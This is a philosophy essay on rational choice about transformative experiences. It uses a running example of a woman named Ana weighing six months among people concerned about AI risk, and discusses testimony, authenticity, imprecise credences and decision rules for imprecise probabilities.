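Dougherty and her co-authors describe three sources of evidence about the value of an experience one has never had. The first is testimony, which they illustrate with a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. The closet gives customers an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands have tried it, all of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary doesn't know what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in.

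Paul has said that she accepts this verdict, both here and in a simplified durian case where half of those who try the fruit quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. Mary's credence that she would like it should then be 0.5, and whether she should try it depends on her attitude to risk. Paul argues that transformative experiences are special because people often disagree widely about their value, but people also disagree widely about the value of many familiar things. By accepting the verdict on the Mystery Closet, Paul has given up the claim that a chooser must know what an experience is like before she can value it. Her objection now rests on the quality of the evidence.

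We can also tell from others' behaviour whether an experience is good or bad for them. When a dog called Sparky races along a beach, chases a seagull and wags his tail, anyone can see that he is enjoying himself, even though nobody knows what it is like to be Sparky. Similarly, a lifelong teetotaller can tell that a laughing, affectionate drunk is having a good time, and someone who has never had depression can see that a friend who has stopped eating and sleeping properly is doing badly.

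The last source is the chooser's own experience of similar things. Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, so someone who has always hated anchovies, parmesan and soy sauce will probably hate Vegemite. Harman and Kind reasoned about parenthood in the same way, from their experience of looking after a sibling and babysitting. In each case the chooser knows part of what the new experience is like.

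Yuri Cath develops this last point in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, arguing that knowing what something is like comes in degrees, so some versions of Paul's argument may use the phrase in two senses. Only a parent can know fully what parenthood is like, and one may have to know something about what it is like to value it. But Paul needs the same degree of knowledge in both premises, and partial knowledge may be enough for a valuation.

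Dougherty and her co-authors think Paul's examples seemed so persuasive because she conflates not knowing what a particular experience is like with not knowing which of several experiences one will have. In one of her vampire examples, a new vampire might find chicken blood disgusting and crave human blood, which polite vampire society forbids. That is a reason to hesitate before the bite, but the human's problem is that she can't tell whether she will be a contented vampire or a disgusted one. Decision theory is designed to handle this sort of uncertainty. A commuter who doesn't know whether she will walk home wet or dry is in the same position, even though she knows what both are like.

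This diagnosis fits the vampire case well, but it fits less well when the chooser knows roughly what will happen to her and still can't tell how much it would matter. For example, she may be sure that she will love her child and lose sleep, but have no idea how to weigh the love against the lost sleep. She can also distinguish outcomes by how much she will value them, but she will probably have poorer evidence about that than about losing sleep.

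Advisers often disagree, and Bykvist compares the problem to buying wine without tasting it. A sensible buyer asks people who know both wine and what she tends to enjoy, and when they disagree, she gives more weight to those she trusts more. He would treat parenthood the same way. A would-be parent should look at the average effect on people like herself, then ask parents she trusts how having children affected them and, above all, why. Their reasons help her judge which parents she resembles. If a friend was miserable because he had no help, but her child would have four grandparents nearby, his experience is weaker evidence of how she would fare. Whether such evidence can justify credences as exact as 0.3 or 0.6 is a separate question.

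### Ana's total

Ana can now finish the calculation. Suppose she has talked to people who spent time among those worried about AI, and has thought about earlier occasions when she became absorbed in a cause. She settles on credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three ways the immersion might end, and uses her present values throughout. (Whether she ought to use her present values is also a separate question.)

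| How the immersion ends | Credence | Utility by her present values | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Concerned, with her plans intact | 0.3 | +6 | +1.8 |
| Convinced, with her life reorganised | 0.2 | −10 | −2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.7 |

Declining is worth 0, so she declines. She thinks there is only a one in five chance that she would reorganise her life, but that chance lowers the expected value of accepting by more than the chance of a useful education raises it.

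The −10 can be an average over several higher-order outcomes, so Ana need not know exactly how much she would value the convinced life. She might give a credence of 0.25 to valuing it at −22, 0.5 to valuing it at −10, and 0.25 to valuing it at +2, because it might suit her even by her present standards. These average −10, so the total in the table stays the same. Ana can therefore give the convinced life a number even though Paul is right that she can't imagine it from the inside.

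She has to be careful about where the number comes from. If she asks converts how they like their new lives, their answers will mostly reflect the values they now have. To estimate how she values such a life today, she would do better to ask whether they left their jobs, what they now earn, whether they moved, and which friends they still see. She can then consider how much each change matters to her. She may learn more about these changes from an old friend who watched someone convert than from the convert.

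The result is sensitive to small changes in Ana's credences. If she shifts 0.05 of her credence from ending convinced to ending concerned, the total becomes −0.5 + 2.1 − 1.5, or +0.1, and she should go.

### Adding the value of discovery

The table does not yet include any wish to find out for its own sake. If discovery is one value among others, as Bykvist suggested, Ana can add it to the rest. Immersion then comes out ahead if she values the discovery it would bring at more than 0.7. Fairly modest curiosity would be enough, since 0.7 is less than the 1 she would lose in wasted time if she ended unconvinced.

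This assumes that she makes the discovery however the immersion ends. If she wants to discover who she would become as a convert, she has only a 0.2 chance of finding out, and the discovery would have to be worth more than 3.5 for her to go. She valued each new self at 3 in the comparison with the sceptics and the sect. Adding 0.2 × 3 to the −0.7 gives −0.1, so she still narrowly declines. Under Paul's procedure, the same curiosity was enough reason for her to go, because nothing counted against it.

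The sect, which ranked first when only discovery counted, now also fares much worse. Suppose Ana, by her present values, rates life in the sect at −20. A 0.6 chance of that life contributes −12, and the discovery adds only 1.8. A group that is good at changing its recruits now scores badly if it turns them into people whose lives Ana would not want.

Ana must not count the same benefit twice. Bykvist says that a chooser should first ask whether she wants to know something for its own sake or for the sake of something else. If Ana is curious about the arguments because understanding them would help her plan, the +6 for ending concerned may already include that benefit. The extra term should include only the curiosity she would still have if the knowledge were useless to her. Testimony can lead to the same double counting, because parents who say how much they value having had children may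 be including the pleasure of having found out what it is like.

### Sally and the charge of inauthenticity

According to Pettigrew, Paul accepts that a chooser can split the outcomes by how much she will value them and form credences about them, but objects to basing those credences on other people's reports. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both and can imagine eating each. A would-be parent has no comparable memory, so she has to rely on what parents say. Paul thinks a major decision made this way is no longer really the person's own. She warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of by personal deliberation.

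Paul's example is Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled. She then learns that, according to the evidence, she would be better off childless, and decides for that reason alone not to have a child. Paul calls this way of deciding "bizarre", and Bykvist's review of her book quotes her as saying that Sally would be "giving up autonomy for the sake of rationality". Paul also describes the reverse case of Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable but has one because the evidence favours it.

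Pettigrew replies that deferring to other people is different from learning about oneself from them. Suppose 70 per cent of the parents in a large survey put a high utility on being a parent, and a reader of the survey adopts 0.7 as his credence that he would too. If he learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in every other part of life, he would drop the 0.7, because the survey would no longer be evidence about him. Someone who was merely following the majority would have no reason to drop it. A person who obeys a moral code he doesn't share differs from both, because the utilities he acts on aren't his.

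Dougherty and her co-authors trace the charge to an ambiguity in the word "first-personal". A decision can be first-personal because the chooser imagines each future from the inside, or because she is trying to satisfy her own desires. They find it plausible that authenticity requires the second but see no reason for it to require the first. A customer who enters the Mystery Closet because thousands of people recommend it is still trying to get something she herself will value. They don't find Anne bizarre either, since she has only changed her mind about what would be good for her.

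Bykvist says much the same about Sally. She wants a child because she thinks it will make her happy. When she learns that it probably won't, she acts on the same wish for happiness with better information. He suggests that Paul must have in mind a different Sally, who had no view of her own and stayed childless because a social scientist told her to. That Sally would be handing control of her life to someone else, but people can use evidence without doing that.

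*Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (Bykvist and Stefánsson, 2017) replies that Paul's conclusion that transformative choices can't be rational is conditional on what she calls a cultural paradigm, in which people choose between futures by imagining how each would feel. Bykvist and Stefánsson doubt that most people decide this way. If they are right, a person who consults other people's reports gives up nothing, because she is deciding as she ordinarily would.

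Another critic has pointed out a difficulty in Paul's own account. In later work, Paul defines an authentic choice partly as one that the chooser bases on imaginative acquaintance with what she is choosing. But Sally has never had a child, so she didn't base her original wish for one on imaginative acquaintance either. By this definition, her wish was already inauthentic, so the evidence can't have replaced an authentic preference with an inauthentic one. Paul could loosen the definition so that a choice is authentic if it expresses what the chooser cares about most. But then Bykvist's Sally, who cares about being happy, chooses authentically both before and after she reads the evidence.

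Perhaps Sally wants a child for its own sake, and her belief about happiness was only part of her reason. This seems the most sympathetic way to read Paul, because it would be odd for such a person to give up on children over a survey of well-being. But expected utility theory doesn't require her to, because utility covers everything she values. If having a child is worth +5 to her in itself and the evidence shows that she would lose 2 in happiness, the total is +3 and she should have the child. She would be wrong to treat a measure of happiness as her whole utility, but she can still take the survey into account.

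The example supports Paul's critics, and Paul has conceded a good deal to them. In one of her 2015 replies, she allowed that Sally could change her preference in response to clear-cut evidence without losing her authenticity. In the 2019 symposium, she wrote that expert advice solves the problem of the missing value. It still can't give the chooser an understanding of what she is choosing. A blind man can learn from others that green would be his favourite colour if he could see, but this doesn't teach him what green looks like. He may reasonably regret that, but he can still use what he has learned to decide about the operation.

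Paul's lobotomy example is a better objection than the Sally example, and Pettigrew's own test shows why. He would discard a survey if the respondents' values differed drastically from his in everything else. Vampires may well differ this much from humans, and so may people who have reorganised their lives around AI risk, because the experience has changed what they value. Their contentment is good evidence of how much Ana would value the convinced life once she was living it, but much weaker evidence of how much she values it now. A survey of contented converts could therefore make her more certain of the +8 without changing the −10.

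## Imprecise credences and indeterminate values

Ana declined because she put her chance of ending up convinced at 0.2, and at 0.15 she would have gone. If a friend asked why she chose 0.2 and not 0.15, she would have little to say, because 0.2 is more precise than her knowledge supports.

### More than one set of odds

The Ellsberg paradox shows what an exact credence can leave out. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single credence makes sense of this. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think a red ball is less than 50 per cent likely to be drawn from the second. If she also prefers it when black wins, she must think the same about a black ball. But every ball is one or the other, so her two credences must add up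 to 100 per cent, which they can't do if both are below 50.

These people may be making a mistake, but they may also be right to treat the urns differently, since they know the odds for the first and can only guess at the odds for the second. A credence of 0.5 in both cases leaves out this difference.

Philosophers who think the difference matters represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one, and call this state an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact credences, and the committee represents what the person believes. If every member thinks rain is more likely than not, the person does too. If the members' credences in rain run from 0.4 to 0.9, those are the person's lowest and highest credences, and she has no single credence between them.

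Suppose Ana's committee agrees that she has an even chance of ending unconvinced. The members disagree about the other half. One gives 0.05 to her ending convinced and 0.45 to her ending concerned, another gives 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest fall in between. If *p* is a member's credence that she will end convinced, that member's total for immersion is

−1 × 0.5 + 6 × (0.5 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 2.5 − 16*p*

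| Credence in "convinced" | Credence in "concerned" | Expected utility of immersion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | +1.7 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | +0.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −2.3 |

Going therefore has an expected-value range for Ana, which is the interval of expected utilities an option gets when credences or utilities are sets. The range is −2.3 to 1.7. Declining is still worth 0, so going is better than staying at home on the credences in her set below about 0.156, and worse on the others.

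She has to keep the credences in each member of the set together. If she wrote down only the separate intervals, 0.05 to 0.3 for "convinced" and 0.2 to 0.45 for "concerned", she might combine the two upper ends with the 0.5 for "unconvinced", and her credences would add up to 1.25. A wider set also doesn't help her with endings she hasn't thought of, because the credences in every member are divided among the same three.

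### When statistics about other people are not knowledge

Ana could admit that 0.2 is a rough figure and act on it anyway. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that this is not permissible, and Pettigrew presents her argument as a defence of Paul against fine-graining. Applied to adoption, her argument goes like this.

1. A credence can count as knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can.
2. A credence taken from statistics about one group is not knowledge if the person can't rule out belonging to another relevant group with different statistics.
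3. When the stakes are high, many other groups are relevant.
4. A would-be parent who relies on statistics about all parents can't rule out that the figures are different for adoptive parents, or for parents with as much help from family and friends as she would have.
5. So her exact credences are not knowledge.
6. Credences give a person a reason to act only if they are knowledge, and what she may do depends on the strongest claim about probabilities that she knows.
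7. So she may act only on the wider set of probability functions that fits what she does know.

Moss thinks that a credence can be knowledge, just as a belief that it is raining can be. In Moss's view, to be 50 per cent confident that Kenny is in Hamburg is to believe outright that he is 50 per cent likely to be there, and a person can know this. Suppose two people are both 60 per cent confident that a coin will land heads. The first knows the coin's true chance, which is 60 per cent. The second is relying on an expert who is usually right about coins but made the number up this time. Both are reasonable and have the right number, but only the first has knowledge.

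A review of Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a walker who may know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is. This is enough to make it irrational for her to turn right. The reviewer's biggest worry is that people can normally know only what is true. The restaurant is either on the left or it isn't, so it is hard to see what would make "probably on the left" true. Moss has an account of this, but her argument about transformative choices doesn't depend on its details, and Pettigrew grants her the concept of probabilistic knowledge.

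Her claim about statistics is easier to accept. About 0.7 per cent of living people will die within a year, so someone who has just met Pettigrew might be 0.7 per cent confident that he will. But that person also knows that he is a 35-year-old man, and hasn't ruled out that the death rate for men, or for people of his age, is quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Transformative Experience* gives an example closer to parenthood. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience.

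Ana's position is worse, because she can't resolve it by making up her mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of people who spend six months among the worried end up convinced. The figure is 5 per cent for those with settled careers and 30 per cent for those who are easily absorbed in causes. Ana has a settled career and is easily absorbed in causes, and nobody has a figure for people who are both. This is the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different statistics, and it is unclear which group's statistics she should use.

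Moss would presumably let Ana say only that her chance of ending up convinced is between 0.05 and 0.3. Even that range may be too narrow, since people with both traits might convert at a rate outside it.

If Moss is right, transformative choices are not special in the way Paul thought. Pettigrew imagines a doctor treating a patient with a serious illness. She knows that a treatment cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial and made the other 2 per cent much worse, but she can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group with a different cure rate. By Moss's standard she doesn't know that the treatment has a 98 per cent chance of working, although nobody's values are about to change and she isn't choosing for herself. Moss agrees with Paul that the stakes matter. Someone who has tried neither Vegemite nor Marmite can rely on other people's reports to choose between them, because little is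 at stake.

### Building the doubt into the credences

Pettigrew agrees that a would-be parent who copies a statistic about all parents doesn't have knowledge. But he thinks her credences aren't even justified, so Moss doesn't need probabilistic knowledge to explain what is wrong with them. Suppose he sees one of two identical twins, Craig and Charlie, in the supermarket, and knows that he can't tell them apart. He has no right to be confident that it is Craig, even if it is. Likewise, a would-be parent who knows that other groups might be relevant has no right to be confident in credences copied from the statistic about all parents.

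This seems to make things worse for fine-graining, because hardly anyone denies that a rational person needs justified credences. But Pettigrew thinks the problem is copying a single statistic, and he has a better method. He imagines deciding whether to adopt as someone who enjoys spending time with his nieces and nephew and is moderately anxious. His background evidence suggests that people who like being with children value parenthood about as much as parents in general do, but that anxious people may value it quite differently. He doesn't know how differently, so he gives a credence to each possibility and combines these with the statistics for all parents. This lets him give each group the weight he thinks it deserves without ruling any out.

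Ana can do the same. She might give a credence of 0.4 to her career being the better guide to how she will react, and 0.6 to her habit of becoming absorbed. Her credence in ending convinced is then

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2

and she declines, as before. If she swaps the two weights, her credence falls to 0.15 and she should go.

She now has to justify a weight of 0.4 instead of a credence of 0.2, which is no easier. In his example, Pettigrew assumes that the adopter's credences about anxious people are justified by background evidence. The method works well when a person has evidence like that. A doctor who has seen many kinds of patient may have it, but Ana has talked to only a handful of people and almost certainly doesn't.

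Moss could also reply that Pettigrew's method produces justified credences but not knowledge, because a person may overlook a trait that will affect how she fares. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too strict. By the same standard, someone with a lot at stake could almost never know that rain was at least 50 per cent likely in the next ten minutes, since hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain.

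Moss might then say that knowledge is only an ideal, but Pettigrew doubts that it is always the right one. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella could know that rain is at least 50 per cent likely, or she could have a justified belief, short of knowledge, that it is at least 90 per cent likely. The knowledge would not obviously serve her better than the belief.

Pettigrew argues convincingly that people may act on credences that fall short of knowledge, since they constantly have to and would otherwise have very little to go on. But he hasn't shown that Ana's evidence supports one exact credence, and he doesn't really claim to. He allows that evidence may justify a whole set of credence functions, and that a person may then adopt any of them, provided she follows the one she adopts. Ana could adopt 0.1 and go, or 0.2 and decline, with equal justification. As he notes, one of the rules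 for choosing with imprecise credences permits the same acts. So Ana shouldn't treat 0.2 as the only reasonable figure, even if Moss is wrong about why.

### Refusing the unknown

Better statistics would narrow Ana's credences. But if she doesn't yet have a utility for the convinced life, as Paul sometimes suggests, statistics can't help her estimate it.

John Collins raises the problem through neophobia, the avoidance of what is new or unknown. He thinks a person can be neophobic without being irrational and that decision theory should allow for this. Fine-graining therefore seems to him an inadequate answer to Paul.

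The durian breakfast illustrates what is missing. Suppose the diner values the pineapple at 4 and thinks she is equally likely to value the durian at 10 or at −2. The durian's expected utility is also 4, so she should be indifferent, and if the restaurant then makes the durian slightly cheaper, she ought to order it. Once she has averaged the durian's possible values, knowing what she will get with the pineapple gives her no further reason to prefer it.

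A defender of fine-graining can explain much of her reluctance. If new foods have usually disappointed her, she should lower her credence in the outcome worth 10. If trying them makes her nervous, she can subtract something from the value of both outcomes. If a disgusting breakfast would ruin her day, −2 is too high a value for it. These adjustments probably explain why most people who stick to pineapple do so.

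But suppose that after making them all, the diner still finds the durian slightly ahead, and she still wants the pineapple because she doesn't trust the numbers she is averaging. This is much like preferring the urn whose contents one knows. At breakfast the preference seems timid, because a person who always refuses new dishes will probably eat worse over a lifetime than one who follows the averages. That argument is weaker when the choice comes only once and the loss would be large. If Ana says that she won't risk her career on a number she can barely defend, it is hard to call her irrational.

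An orthodox theorist may still be able to explain her preference. Bradley (2015) argues that the value of a chance need not rise in proportion to its size. Going from no chance of a prize to a 50 per cent chance may be worth more to someone than going from 50 per cent to certainty. The first urn definitely gives her a 50 per cent chance. The second may give her a much better or much worse chance, but the better chance would add less value for her than the worse one would take away. So she prefers the first urn, and Bradley shows that this preference is compatible with Bayesian decision theory, which includes expected utility theory.

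This account works well for the urns but less well for the diner. The mix of balls in an urn gives each colour a definite chance of being drawn, even if nobody knows that chance. The diner doesn't know how much she will value a taste, and there may be no definite chance that she will like it.

Other people like uncertainty. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) argues that danger is part of what makes mountaineering worthwhile, so a climb without it would be a different experience. She thinks risk is also part of the value of some transformative experiences. For example, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and if she keeps helping her students, she is proud partly because she faced that risk.

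Randell criticises a standard way of measuring utilities, which Pettigrew uses in his later work. The method gives the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. If a person is indifferent between having a third outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. The method assumes that people value a gamble only for its possible outcomes, so it will give the wrong answer for someone who values the risk itself. Collins's neophobe and Randell's mountaineer want opposite things, but both care about the uncertainty as well as the outcomes, and the usual calculation assigns value only to the outcomes.

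### Having no single utility

Collins suggests that neophobia might fit into the decision theory of the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi allows for indeterminate utility, where a set of utility functions represents a person's values instead of a single function. He calls exact utilities "extremely unrealistic" in a footnote to *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), but thinks it quite realistic to attribute sets of utility functions to people, whether or not they think of their values that way.

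It is easy to imagine someone with utilities like this. Offered the choice in Randell's example, she might refuse to give up the third outcome for a 40 per cent chance of the best one but gladly give it up for an 80 per cent chance. For chances in between, she might have no settled answer, however long she thought about it. Her utility for the third outcome would then be somewhere from 4 to 8, and there might be no more precise value to find.

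Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes indeterminate credence from not knowing one's own mind. He uses "imprecise" more narrowly than most philosophers do, for a person who is committed to one exact credence but can't say what it is. She ought to make all her choices as if she had found it. Someone whose credence is indeterminate may know her own mind well. She has considered several probability functions and counts them all as permissible. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, says that her indeterminacy doesn't come from an incomplete attempt to discover her credences.

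Levi treats values in the same way, but Pettigrew does not. For Pettigrew, Ana has a utility for the convinced life but is unsure what it is. If she thought it equally likely to be −10 or +8, she could average them to get −1, and immersion would be worth +1.1. If her utility is instead indeterminate, there is no true value for her to guess, so she has no reason to give each number a credence and cannot use credences to average them.

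What she gets instead is another range. With her original credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and with *u* as the utility of the convinced life, immersion is worth

−1 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 + *u* × 0.2 = 1.3 + 0.2*u*

As *u* runs from −10 to +8, this rises from −0.7 to 2.9. It passes 0 when *u* is −6.5, so immersion is better than declining over most of the range.

Levi also holds that a person whose credences and utilities are both indeterminate should pair every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function. Seidenfeld speculates that this rule goes back to when Levi was a student preparing to become a rabbi and came to think that "ought" does not follow from "is". If it does not, what a person believes places no limit on what she may value.

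| What is left open | What Ana holds fixed | Expected-value range of immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in "convinced", from 0.05 to 0.3 | Utility of "convinced" at −10 | −2.3 to 1.7 |
| Utility of "convinced", from −10 to +8 | Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | −0.7 to 2.9 |
| Both | Credence in "unconvinced" at 0.5 | −2.3 to 3.1 |

The last row could help Ana decide whether to go. If she learned that her chance of ending convinced was below about 0.156, immersion would be worth more than 0 at every utility from −10 to +8, so she could go without settling how much the convinced life is worth. If she learned that her chance was 0.3, the range would still run from −2.3 to 3.1, so the statistics would not help her decide. A high chance of conversion counts against going if she values the convinced life at −10, but slightly in favour if she values it at +8.

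Indeterminate utility gives Collins much of what he wants. On Levi's view, a person may choose an option if it is best according to at least one permissible pairing. Ana may therefore decline, since declining is best if the convinced life is worth −10, but she may also go. Both her caution and a bolder person's curiosity are rational. But the view doesn't permit every refusal. A customer at the Mystery Closet has heard such good reports of it that all her permissible utilities for going in should be positive, so staying out isn't best according to any of them.

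However, Collins is extending Levi's theory to a new kind of case. According to Collins, Levi applied indeterminate utility mainly to conflicts of value and to puzzles about risk such as the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a sure gain in a way that expected utility theory can't explain. Levi's book *Hard Choices* is about people who must act before they have balanced their competing values. Someone torn between her career and her family knows roughly what she would do if she put either one first, and this limits the utilities she can take seriously. Ana's −10 and +8 resemble such a conflict, because they come from her present values and from those she might later have.

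A wholly unknown value has no such limits. If Ana can't tell what the convinced life would be worth, she has no clear reason to stop at −10 and +8. With limits of −100 and +100, her range would run from −18.7 to 21.3, which is too wide to help her choose. To narrow it, she needs evidence about how people like her fare, which is the evidence Paul's critics recommended. So indeterminate utility is most useful to a chooser who already knows a fair amount about the life she is considering but can't reduce what she knows to one number.

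Even she can no longer simply choose the option with the highest expected utility, because that option may differ from one permissible valuation to another. Doody shows in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that this rule is hard to replace. When the values of uncertain outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be ranked against one another on a single scale, no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

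## Rules for choosing between ranges of expected value

Ana's credence that she will end up convinced ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, so immersion is worth between −2.3 and 1.7 to her, while declining is worth 0. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when an option's value is a range, and they differ on what she may do.

| Rule | Which options it permits | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
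| E-admissibility | Any option that is best on at least one credence in the set | Go or decline |
| Maximality | Any option, unless one particular alternative is better on every credence | Go or decline |
| Interval dominance | Any option, unless an alternative's lowest expected value is above its highest | Go or decline |
| Gamma-maximin | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | Decline |
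| Hurwicz rule | The option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | Depends on the weight |
| Levi's two-stage rule | The most secure of the E-admissible options | Decline |
| Conservative rule | Only an option that is best on every credence | Neither |

### Rules that leave both options open

Immersion is best on those of Ana's credences that put her chance of conversion below about 0.156, and declining is best on the rest, so both options are E-admissible. Maximality removes an option only if the same alternative is better on every credence, so it also keeps both. Interval dominance is stricter still, because the alternative's lowest expected value must exceed the option's highest. It would remove immersion only if declining were worth more than 1.7, and declining only if immersion were worth more than 0 on every credence.

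These three rules always agree when the choice is between one uncertain option and one fixed value, but they can disagree when there are more options. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows this with six bets on a coin, where the bettor knows only that the chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Permitted by |
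|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three rules |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three rules |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three rules |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality and interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Every rule excludes bet 4, because its highest expected value is below the certain 2.35 from bet 5. Bet 6 is worse than bet 1 at every chance of heads the bettor considers possible, but their ranges overlap, so interval dominance doesn't exclude it. This is a good reason not to rely on interval dominance, which compares one option's highest expected value with another's lowest, even if no single credence would produce both values.

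Bet 5 is harder to judge. No single alternative beats it at every possible chance of heads, so it passes maximality. But at each possible chance, some other bet is better, so it is not E-admissible.

Levi thinks a rational person should reject options like bet 5. He imagines two gambles on the same claim. One wins $55 if the claim is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other wins $55 if the claim is false and loses $45 if it is true. Whatever the probability of the claim, one of the gambles is worth at least $5, so refusing both is never best. If the possible win is instead $45 and the possible loss $55, refusing both is best when the claim is about as likely as not. Levi objects that maximality treats the two cases alike by permitting refusal in both.

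Peter Walley, who defends maximality, points out that the two rules coincide if a person can also randomise between her options. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the $55 gambles has an expected value of $5 whatever her credence, so maximality also rules out refusing. Levi replies that most real decisions don't offer every such mixture.

The dispute would matter to Ana if she could also spend the six months among AI risk sceptics. Suppose that, on each of her credences, at least one of the two groups was worth more than staying at home, but neither group was worth more than staying at home on all of them. Levi would then say that she may not stay at home, although she could have stayed if only one of the groups had been available. Maximality would still permit her to stay.

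### Rules that usually pick one

Gamma-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest value is −2.3 for immersion and 0 for declining, so Ana declines. This is less pessimistic than ordinary maximin, which would use only the −10 she gets if she reorganises her life. The two rules give the same answer when a person knows nothing about the probabilities.

Under Gamma-maximin, the most pessimistic committee member still decides. Ana would decline if one member put her chance of conversion at 0.3 and all the others put it at 0.05. Gamma-maximax, the optimistic counterpart, compares the highest expected values, and under it she would go.

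Troffaes also notes that under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, a person who narrows her set of credences never ends up with more permitted options, and often has fewer. Gamma-maximin, by contrast, usually picks a single option even when she is completely ignorant, so getting a definite answer from it doesn't show that Ana knows enough to justify one.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, lets her choose how optimistic to be. If she gives a weight of *w* to the highest expected value and the rest to the lowest, immersion is worth

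1.7 × *w* − 2.3 × (1 − *w*) = 4*w* − 2.3

and she goes only if *w* is above 0.575. If she weights the two ends equally, the result is −0.3 and she declines.

But it is hard to see how Ana could justify a particular weight. A weight of 0.4 gives −0.7, the same as a credence of 0.2 gave her, and a weight of 0.6 gives +0.1, the same as a credence of 0.15. She turned to ranges because she couldn't say why she chose a credence of 0.2 over 0.15, and she now has to explain her choice of weight instead.

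The weight also implies different chances of conversion for different choices, so it cannot be treated as her credence. With a weight of 0.6, she treats her chance of conversion as 0.15 when she considers immersion. She would treat it as 0.2 if offered a bet that pays out if she ends up convinced, because a high chance of conversion is the good end of the range for that bet.

Levi's two-stage rule applies caution only to E-admissible options. Ana first keeps these options, which are the ones that are best on at least one of her credences, and then chooses the most secure of them. Levi allows security to mean either the worst possible outcome or the lowest expected value. Declining is more secure on both measures, since 0 is better than a worst outcome of −10 and a lowest expected value of −2.3.

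Gamma-maximin gives the same answer here, but the two rules can differ when there are more options. In the coin example, Gamma-maximin picks bet 5 for its guaranteed 2.35. Levi's rule has already rejected bet 5, so it picks bet 3, whose lowest expected value is 2.28. A cautious person who follows Levi's rule gives up only 0.07 in lowest expected value, and she avoids bet 5, knowing that some other bet has a higher expected value whatever the chance of heads.

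Under Levi's rule, oddly, adding an option can also make a rejected one permissible. If she can only take one of his $55 gambles or refuse, the cautious choice is to refuse. If she is also offered the opposite gamble, refusing is no longer E-admissible, so the gamble she would have turned down becomes permissible. Levi accepts this because he thinks E-admissible options have no overall ranking, so a choice among them doesn't reveal one.

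### Unanimity and the freedom to choose a credence

The conservative rule permits an option only if it is best on every credence. Pettigrew illustrates it with someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.4 to 0.9. Taking an umbrella is best at 0.9 and leaving it is best at 0.4, so the rule permits neither, although the person must do one or the other. Ana is in the same position. If the rule is right, she will act irrationally whatever she does, which may describe her predicament but doesn't help her choose.

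Pettigrew calls E-admissibility a liberal rule. It permits Ana to choose an act if at least one credence justified by her evidence recommends it. It is the rule that permits the same acts as orthodox theory does when she may adopt any justified credence, because she could then adopt the one that recommends the act.

This makes the dispute about whether Ana's credences should be exact less important, since the answer affects what she may do only over a series of choices. If she has adopted 0.2, she must use 0.2 in her next decision too, unless she learns something new. Levi places no such restriction on her, and may let her decline one offer because conversion is likely and a second because it is unlikely.

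### Two bets that together can't lose

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact credences. In his argument, he considers someone who is about to be offered two bets, one right after the other, on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow".

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

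She cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and won't change her opinion about the claim in between. If she takes both bets, she is certain to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake.

A person with an exact credence can't make this mistake. She wants bet A if her credence is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so she always wants at least one. If her credence instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Refusing is E-admissible each time, so she may refuse A, then refuse B, and miss the $5 she would have gained by taking both.

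Elga considers several ways of preventing this. One is for the agent to value every bet at the midpoint of her credences, which is much like a Hurwicz rule with equal weights. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga finds it strange that evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45 should support a price of exactly $45. He thinks a rule this strict removes the reason for having imprecise credences.

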